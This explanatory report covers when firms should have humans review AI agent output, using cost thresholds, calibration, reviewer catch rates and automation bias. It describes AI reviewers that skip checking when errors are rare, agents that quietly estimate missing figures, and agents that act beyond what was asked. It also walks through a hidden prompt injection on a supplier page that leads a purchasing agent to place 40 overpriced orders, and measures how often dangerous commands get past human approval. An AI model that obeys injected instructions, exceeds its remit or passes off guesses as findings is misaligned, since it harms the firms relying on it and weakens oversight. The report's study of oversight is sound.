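Both theories multiply success rates, which can make long tasks look harder than they are. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents carry out sequences of operations on simulated business software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it did them separately. If errors were independent, it would have completed about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. An agent that could handle the early segments could usually handle the later ones too. Part of the gap also comes from the grading, which ignored some earlier mistakes that didn't affect the end of the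 chain.

A success rate of 72.7% over 20 segments corresponds to an error rate of about 1.6% per segment, not 5.1%. At the lower rate, the best interval for a check that costs as much as 4 segments would double from 7 segments to 14. A firm that measures its error rate on isolated steps may therefore check too often.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then had them look up one word after another and keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps. For models that don't reason before answering,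 going back to a checkpoint has an extra benefit if it also removes the failed steps from the model's context.

Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), suggested that it might be roughly constant, so that an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), however, argues that the data would look the same if each task had a constant risk but some tasks were harder than others, because the hard tasks would tend to fail early and leave the easier ones. In either case, a firm could check less often once a task has passed a few checks. If tasks differ in difficulty, it should also check more often after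 a failure.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline but finds that real runs tend either to go well or to derail completely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes and many never recovered from the first one. A derailed agent is therefore unlikely to notice, so outside checks are still necessary even if most runs need few of them.

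A firm does not need to assume that errors are independent if it counts how many tries segments of different lengths take. If segments of k steps take A tries on average and each check takes c calls, the work takes A(k + c)/k calls per step. In Zhao and colleagues' test, segments of 1, 4 and 16 steps took an average of 1.05, 1.21 and 2.08 tries. With a check that takes 4 calls, that comes to 5.2, 2.4 and 2.6 calls per step, so segments of 4 steps use the fewest calls of the three lengths.

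## Choosing which outputs a human reviews

A firm whose AI produces thousands of outputs has to decide which ones people will review. People can review everything, nothing, a random sample, or only the outputs that a warning signal flags as doubtful.

### Four policies compared

The automated check from earlier sections accepts 30% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of good ones, which leaves about 5.6% of GPT-5.5's accepted outputs wrong. Suppose a firm has 1,000 of these accepted outputs, 56 of them wrong. Each review costs $86, as in GDPval, and each uncaught error costs $2,000. Reviewers catch 70% of the wrong outputs they read, an assumption the next section compares with real reviewers. A flag marks 200 outputs, including 40 of the 56 wrong ones.

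| Policy | Cost of reviews | Errors that escape | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all | $86,000 | 17 | $33,600 | $119,600 |
| Review none | $0 | 56 | $112,000 | $112,000 |
| Review 200 at random | $17,200 | 48 | $96,300 | $113,500 |
| Review the 200 flagged | $17,200 | 28 | $56,000 | $73,200 |

These totals leave out the cost of correcting the errors that reviewers catch. Reviewing everything costs more than reviewing nothing, because the average review costs $86 and prevents only $78 of losses. Reviewing a random sample loses the same $8 per review on average, but on fewer outputs, so its total falls between the two.

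*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) calculates the highest price worth paying for a review by dividing the reduction in losses by the number of cases sent to people. That price is $280 for flagged outputs and $78 for outputs chosen at random.

### The rule for one output

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, and g the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. Using the output unread costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs R, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cost p(1 − g)L. The firm should therefore escalate the output to a reviewer if

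**p × g × L > R**

With the figures above, the threshold for p is 86/(0.7 × 2,000), or about 6%. It depends heavily on what an error would cost:

| Loss from an escaped error | Review if the chance of an error exceeds |
|---|---|
| $100 | never worth reviewing |
| $500 | 25% |
| $2,000 | 6.1% |
| $10,000 | 1.2% |
| $100,000 | 0.12% |

One threshold for all of a firm's work would therefore waste reviews on internal notes and let errors through in contracts. The threshold rises when reviewers catch fewer errors, because each review is worth less. If they catch 40% of errors, the threshold for a $2,000 error would be 11%. It also rises when reviewers are scarce, because an hour spent on one output delays another.

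Catching an error also creates work. If every caught error leads to a $361 redo and p is the chance of error, reviewing an output costs $86 + $853p on average, using it unread costs $2,000p, and redoing it straight away costs $361. The firm should then use outputs unread when the chance of error is below 7.5% and review them when it is between 7.5% and 32%. Above 32%, redoing the task without a review, or having the AI try again, is cheaper.

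A firm rarely knows p or g, but it can observe their product, which is the share of reviews that find an error. Reviewing a group of outputs pays if that share is above R/L, which is 4.3% in the example. Reviewers there find errors in 14% of the flagged outputs but would find them in only 1.4% of the others.

### Chow's reject option and Deming's inspection rule

Engineers derived the same rule for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best way for such a machine to reject a case instead of guessing. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the rule in a general form, in which the machine should reject a case when the expected loss from its answer is at least the cost of rejecting it. A firm with a 6.1% threshold should therefore use an output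 unread only when its probability of being right is above 93.9%.

To decide whether a human should review an output, a firm only needs to know whether the probability that the output is correct is above a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision.

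The American quality expert W. Edwards Deming applied similar reasoning to deliveries of parts. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), Deming compared the share of defective parts with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share is above that ratio, the factory should inspect every part, and otherwise it should inspect none. Deming thought that inspecting samples to decide whether to accept a batch wasted money and guaranteed that some customers would receive defective products.

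SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the assumptions behind this all-or-none rule, including that a test of the finished product always fails if the part was defective. A factory that skips the first inspection therefore pays for repairs, but no defect reaches a customer. AI output often has no such later test, so L has to include the harm an error does in use.

Flagging divides the outputs into groups with different error rates, which places it between Deming's rule, which treats all parts in a delivery alike, and Chow's, which treats each case separately. The firm can then apply Deming's all-or-none rule to each group. In the example, it should review all 200 flagged outputs and none of the other 800.

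An AI reviewer may itself choose to check either everything or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written briefs and could look up figures in company accounts. When the error rate was 2%, three in four reviewers checked nothing, although partial checks would have had some value. A firm that tells its AI reviewers how rarely errors occur may therefore be paying for reviews that involve no checking. The experiment didn't test human reviewers.

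### When unreviewed errors spread

The all-or-none rule assumes that each error does its damage separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's prices. The agent then places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page might have placed one bad order.

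They express the effect in a formula. Let x be the share of the agent's actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action before any spreading, and β the strength of the spreading. The expected cost per action is

**T(x) = R(1 − x) + hx(1 + βx)**

If β is zero, the cost changes in a straight line with x, so the firm should review everything or nothing. If β is positive, each further unreviewed action does more harm than the last, and partial review can be best. Setting the derivative to zero gives

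x = (R − h) / (2βh)

With R = 1, h = 0.3 and β = 1.5, the firm should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. This costs 0.73 per action, compared with 1 for reviewing everything and 0.75 for reviewing nothing, so the best policy is only 3% cheaper than no review. At this value of β, partial review is best only if h is between 25% and 100% of the cost of a review. The firm should review nothing if h is below that range and everything if h is above it.

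Darapaneni and colleagues' model is conceptual, and they say nobody has estimated h or β from a real system. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general cost model, in which the best level of automation falls as failures become more likely or more severe, or as automation makes them spread more.

The formula also leaves out a benefit of reviewing some actions at random. All 40 bad orders have the same cause, so catching one can stop the rest. If a reviewer checked a random tenth of orders and caught 70% of the bad ones in that sample, they would have about a 50% chance of finding the fault within the first 10 bad orders and a 95% chance within all 40. A firm can therefore gain from random reviews of repetitive work even when the average review doesn't pay for itself.

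### What a flag needs

To apply the threshold, a firm needs a confidence score for each output. The score should be calibrated, which means outputs scored at 95% are right about 95% of the time. If outputs scored at 98% are right only 90% of the time, the firm uses them without review because their scores exceed the 93.9% cut-off. Each skipped review saves $86 but adds $140 in expected losses.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against applying Chow's rule directly to confidence scores estimated from data. These scores are not exact probabilities, so the threshold that is best in theory may be wrong in practice.

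A firm can often correct a badly calibrated score by grouping past outputs with similar scores and counting how many in each group were right. But the score must also separate right outputs from wrong ones. If a model scored every output in the example at 94.4%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 5.6% of the outputs are wrong, but they wouldn't help the firm choose which to review.

The score also has to cover everything the firm will use. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines confidence as the probability that all the critical facts in a document are correct. If software reads ten fields from an invoice and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 90%. A firm that scored each field separately would use the invoice unreviewed, although its 10% chance of containing an error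 is above the 6.1% threshold for review.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to choose a threshold when the scores are unreliable. Its AI judges compared two answers or summaries and predicted which one most people would prefer. Whoever uses the judge first chooses how often it must agree with people.

The method uses several hundred cases that people have already judged. It starts with a very strict threshold and counts how often the verdicts above it differ from the human judgments. Because the sample is small, it calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. It then lowers the threshold step by step while that limit stays within the target, and keeps the lowest threshold that passes.

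In tests, the resulting threshold met the target with at least 90% probability. The safety margin made a large difference. The table shows results for real chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, across 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Share of cases judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every case | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4's verdict if its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
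| Tune GPT-4's threshold without a safety margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade of three judges with a safety margin | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The cascade started with a small model, Mistral-7B, and escalated to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 when confidence was too low. GPT-4 gave 17.5% of the verdicts. A simpler cascade, with a target of 80% agreement with people, judged 77.6% of cases for about a fifth of what GPT-4 cost on all of them. GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time, so this cascade was also more accurate on the cases it judged.

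How many cases a judge can handle depends on the quality of its confidence scores. When Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its confidence, the score was little better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. They got better scores by showing the model examples of several people's preferences, having it simulate each person's verdict, and measuring how often those verdicts agreed. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 percentage points to 10.

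The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases come from the same mix of work as the new ones, although the method still met its targets when the new answers came from different AI models. It covers only agreement with human judgement, so accepted outputs may still contain mistakes that most people would make too. Guaranteeing a low error rate also requires many calibration cases. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 2% of accepted outputs are wrong, a firm would need at least 114 accepted calibration cases, even if none contained an error.

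A system can also meet a guarantee about the average while failing on rare cases. Singh and colleagues studied conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. They sent a case to a person whenever the set didn't contain exactly one answer. A system could meet a 90% guarantee even if its sets contained the right answer for 96% of common cases but less than 1% of rare ones, such as frauds. Across 15 datasets, setting a separate threshold for each class raised the share of rare cases whose sets contained the right answer by an average of 62 percentage points.

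*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a similar safeguard, with a separate error limit for each group of cases. If no threshold meets every limit, the system isn't fit to work without review. The firm must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors, because that would fit the standard to the system.

Newer agents can still judge their own work poorly. For example, some command-line agents often stopped with a wrong solution. Calibration can limit errors, but it may leave most of the work to people, as Cho and Sun's rule did.

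The escalated cases may also be harder for people. In Jung and colleagues' data, individual annotators agreed with the majority 90% of the time on cases the AI judged, but only 82% of the time on cases it escalated. A firm that measures how often its reviewers catch errors in ordinary outputs may therefore overestimate how often they will catch errors in escalated ones.

### An experiment on who should decide

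Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested when a decision should go to a person. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against the known answers.

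In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers used the results to work out how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. But when the AI put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI alone. They trusted their own information too much, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

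The researchers then designed policies from these results and tested them on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements in total.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
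| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Sending people only the uncertain cases gave better results than having them decide everything, and took less than half the time. Showing them the AI's estimate added almost nothing, because an uncertain estimate contains little information.

In a 2026 update, the researchers used the first-stage results to predict outcomes with GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. The best policy would send 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over Sol alone, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o. If people decided every case and could see Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

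A better AI can reduce the value of human review. With GPT-4o, the policy avoided about one error for every 20 cases sent to people. With Sol, it would avoid one for every 35, so the policy would be worthwhile only if an error cost at least 35 times as much as a human decision. This prediction depends on people responding to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from incorrect or ambiguous answers in the dataset.

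The participants were members of the public, and most spent less than a minute on each statement. A specialist who reads a contract for two hours may add much more to the AI's work. But the method would suit specialists too, because a firm could measure their accuracy at each level of AI confidence before deciding which cases to send them.

### Confident errors and random audits

Flagging outputs the AI is unsure about will miss errors it is confident about. In the example, 16 of the 56 wrong outputs are among the 800 that nobody reads, and the firm's records would not reveal them. Chow showed that a machine's error rate can be calculated from how often it rejects cases, but only if its probabilities are right. If the AI were overconfident, the calculated rate would be too low.

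The firm can find out by having people review a random sample of the unflagged outputs. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin of e, with 95% confidence, it needs about

**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²**

reviews. For an error rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 750. At $86 each, these reviews cost about $65,000.

The number of reviews needed hardly depends on how many outputs the firm has, as long as it has many more than 750. The audit would make little sense for the 1,000 outputs in the example, but it would add only 65 cents per output for a firm with 100,000. If auditors catch only 70% of errors, they will find errors in 1.4% of outputs when the true rate is 2%. The firm then has to divide the measured rate by 0.7 to estimate the true rate, and it needs about 1,080 reviews for the same precision.

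A smaller sample is enough if the firm only wants to know whether to review the unflagged outputs too. It then needs to show that reviewers would find errors in fewer than 4.3% of them, and it can be 95% confident of this if reviewers find no errors in 69 randomly chosen outputs. But even when the true error rate is 2%, there is only a 38% chance that they will find no errors in a sample of that size, so the firm will often need more reviews.

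This is close to the batch sampling that Deming disliked. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) points out that acceptance sampling only decides whether to accept a batch and doesn't estimate its error rate. A firm that wants to track its AI's errors over time or recalibrate its threshold therefore needs the larger audit.

Audits can easily miss rare, catastrophic errors. If one output in 1,000 contains such an error, a sample of 750 has a 47% chance of including none of them. The firm would do better to sample more heavily where an error could do the most harm, and to weight the results accordingly when it calculates the overall error rate. When a single error could be ruinous, the threshold for review is so low that people should probably review every output.

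The audit should also measure the reviewers. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends recording how often they accept known machine errors, how often they change correct outputs and how often they disagree with each other. Without these figures, a firm can't tell whether a low error rate comes from good outputs or careless reviewers.

### Where the law requires human involvement

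The law requires some reviews regardless of cost. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan.

Darapaneni and colleagues read this as requiring people to review every such decision. That is too strict, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender may therefore be able to automate its decisions if it has enough staff to handle the challenges.

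Adding a reviewer who always follows the AI doesn't avoid the rule on automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, override their outputs and stop them. The article doesn't generally require a person to review every output. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

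Under the original Act, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as 2 December 2027 and the second to as late as 2 August 2028. A firm can check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to its system.

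## What human reviewers catch and how long they take

Human review helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong, whether a law or a threshold triggered the review. Like any other check, human reviewers have error rates. The previous section assumed that they catch 70% of errors, a false acceptance rate of 30%. Reviewers in recent experiments usually caught less than that, though most had little at stake.

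### When checking is cheaper than doing

Some results come with evidence that a reviewer can check quickly. If an AI finds the clause that limits liability in a 200-page contract, it can quote the clause and give the page number, and the reviewer can confirm it in a minute. If the AI reports that there is no such clause, the reviewer has to read all 200 pages to be sure, which takes as long as doing the task without the AI.

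Many tasks have some parts that are quick to check and others that are slow. In one experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. A reader can quickly see that each listed recipe contains tuna, but has to search the site again to learn whether any are missing. Five of ten attempts ended with a wrong list. In a later experiment in the same paper, people often checked the arithmetic, where a mistake would be obvious, and missed errors elsewhere.

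In GDPval, reviewing an output took 27% as long as doing the task. If the reviewer had to rebuild half of the work to test it, the break-even success rate would rise from 28% to 51%. If they had to rebuild all of it, even a perfect AI would save no time. Developers seem to take this into account. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 38% said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

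Reviewers also have more trouble than writers knowing when they are finished. Writers can usually tell when their work is good enough, but reviewers don't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, discusses this in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article republished by the Kansas Press Association.

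### Reviewing an agent's answers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

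The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to its sources, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three formats, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

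In the third study, each participant judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5. Half of the answers were wrong. They saw four answers in the original display and four in a new one, which added the list of requirements and assumptions, highlighted the relevant evidence and linked to it. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The counts in the first two rows are inferred from the published accuracy figures.

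| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Good answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the reviewer caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Reviewers accepted 46% of wrong answers with both displays. With only 24 wrong answers per display, the true rate could be from about 28% to 65%, so a catch rate of 70% is near the top of the plausible range. With the original display, a review doubled the odds that an accepted answer was right, whereas the hypothetical automated check in earlier sections triples them. The new display saved some time but made people more confident in their mistakes.

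If reviewers catch 54% of errors instead of 70%, the firm in the previous section should review an output only when its chance of being wrong is above 7.9%, up from 6.1%. Reviewing the firm's flagged outputs would still be well worth the cost, because 20% of them are wrong.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents also ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

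The 97% approval rate is a poor measure of how many dangerous commands get through. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users reject 3% of the harmless ones, they would approve 96.9% of requests if they caught every dangerous command and 97.0% if they caught none. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent.

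Measuring the false acceptance rate requires planting commands that users should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. Anthropic's automated check for the same job blocked 89% of them.

Adding the human testers to the automated check would hardly have improved it. The check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of those, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers were working in a test environment and had nothing to lose. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and didn't say how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment.

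People did better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one version, 34 people with no software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. Participants approved 40% of those and 94% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Some approvals of unrequested actions may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they found it useful. Without that action, participants approved 32% of the unrequested actions.

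Being careful with code doesn't seem to make people careful with permissions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

Approval requests can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run setup.py doesn't show what is in the script.

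### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine didn't flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they were under mental load (described in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026).

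The strength of automation bias depends on who does the reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts working in their own field found a much weaker bias or none. Training or discipline may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task.

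AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The key judgement was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the AI's advice led experts to correct 29 wrong judgements and to abandon 38 right ones. Under time pressure, they didn't abandon right judgements more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

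The researchers describe the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so this is not a false acceptance rate. If, hypothetically, the AI had been wrong in a fifth of the assessments, the experts would have given up a correct judgement in about a third of the ones it got wrong.

People may also leave an error alone because fixing it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

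### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Feigh gives the example of airport screening, where staff are more likely to miss an unusual threat than a common one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured this effect in 2005 by having people search for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The last two columns of the table show the miss rates from that study applied to 1,000 images.

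| Images containing a tool | Tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 images | Tools found per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 | 465 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 | 84 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 | 7 |

If reviewers of AI output behave in the same way, fewer errors get past review when the AI is better, even though reviewers miss a larger share of the errors it makes. But each review also catches far fewer errors on average, so each error caught costs more. At $86 per review, reading 1,000 outputs to catch seven errors costs about $12,300 per error, compared with about $185 when half of the outputs are wrong.

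In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people could see rare targets about as well as common ones but were less willing to report them. A reviewer who almost never finds an error may likewise need more evidence before flagging one, which lowers both the catch rate and the false rejection rate.

### Whether more reviewing can make a system less safe

A tired reviewer may miss errors that a fresh one would catch. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that a firm can therefore make its system less safe by escalating more cases.

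Turan's argument is based on a simulation with 125 actions by coding agents. An AI gives each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold go to a human reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Lowering the threshold means fewer dangerous actions skip review, but it also adds to the reviewer's workload, which can cause them to miss more of the dangerous actions they check.

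| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation had no human participants, and Turan says that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue. It shows that more escalation can do harm, but not how many reviews it takes before that happens with real people.

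A firm can calculate how much reviewer fatigue would cancel the benefit of reading every output. In the previous section's example, reviewers who read only the 200 flagged outputs catch 28 of the 40 errors among them. All 1,000 outputs contain 56 errors, so reviewers who read everything catch more errors only if their catch rate stays above 50%.

There is some evidence that performance falls this far. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers in the example lost the same proportion of their catch rate, it would drop from 70% to about 21%, and having them read everything would be a mistake.

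But fewer approval requests don't always make people more careful. In another version of Yan's experiment, participants first set rules for what the assistant could do, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. When the assistant requested approval for actions they hadn't asked for, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the version without rules. Even 18 requests may be too few to cause fatigue, and people who have written their own rules may feel safe enough to relax.

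### How much time people spend checking

Glean, which sells workplace AI software, surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on computers. Its article *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports that respondents also spend 6.4 hours a week making AI usable. A second article, *The hidden work of making AI usable*, divides most of this time into 2.3 hours giving the AI context, 2.2 hours supervising its output and 1.7 hours debugging mistakes.

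Subtracting the 6.4 hours from the 11 would leave a net saving of 4.6 hours a week, but some respondents may already have allowed for that time when they estimated their savings, and people estimate both figures poorly. Glean sells a product that supplies AI with a company's own information, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that missing context wastes time.

The formulas in earlier sections leave out the 2.3 hours spent on context, because M covers only the AI's work and R only the review. A firm should add the cost of this time to each task. If explaining the 404-minute task took 20 minutes, the break-even success rate would rise from 28% to 33%.

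Wu and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. Agents now write much larger changes, and 69% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Hours alone may therefore understate how demanding reviewing is.

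An employee may save time by sending a colleague an unchecked AI report, but the colleague then has to find the errors. The article *AI Debt* argues that organisations should therefore measure the time saved across the whole workflow.

### What helps reviewers

Showing sources helps most when the reviewer can use them to check the answer quickly. The research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the output is easy compared with solving the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. The quoted contract clause is easy to verify, but a long list of references is hard to check and may reassure people who never open them. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, some participants accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting evidence.

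Highlighting doubtful parts has a similar weakness. The new display in their third study marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, but it based those marks on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. Marks from a separate check might work better, but the study didn't test that. Participants also liked the list of assumptions, which can reveal a choice they would otherwise miss, such as whether the aquarium visitors qualify for a local discount.

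One simple improvement is to make errors easy to correct, since people in the labelling experiment left more of them in place when correction took effort. A request for permission could also show which files a command will change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends deliberate pauses, training to recognise fatigue, and rotating reviewers, partly because reviewers' skills may fade. It is a position paper and doesn't test these measures.

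A firm can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the AI output they check. About 80 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate near 70% to within ten percentage points, which costs roughly $6,900 at $86 per review. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, and the firm must remove any that reviewers missed before it sends the work out.

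Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. If 1% of outputs are wrong, adding ten planted errors to every 100 outputs raises that share to 10%. In Wolfe's first experiment, people missed 30% of targets when 1% of images contained one, and 16% when 10% did. In the later experiments, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. Both results come from searching images, so a firm would need to test whether they hold for contracts or code.

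Reviewers can also form their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found this reduces over-reliance, although the pathologists had made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones. The method suits decisions that take a person seconds or minutes, such as classifying an image. For a 404-minute task, it would require the expert to do all the work the AI was meant to save. The expert could instead spend a few minutes writing down what a good answer must contain and roughly what the main figures should be, then compare the AI's output with those notes.

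## Waiting times when reviewers are scarce

The figures so far include only the time people spend working on a task, but a task may also wait for hours before anyone looks at it. In the running example, the AI makes an attempt in 4.5 minutes and a review takes 109 minutes, so one AI running continuously would keep 24 reviewers busy. With fewer reviewers, drafts pile up. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use queueing theory in *Queue & AI* to show that AI can make tasks wait longer even when it reduces the average human time per task.

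### The waiting-time formula

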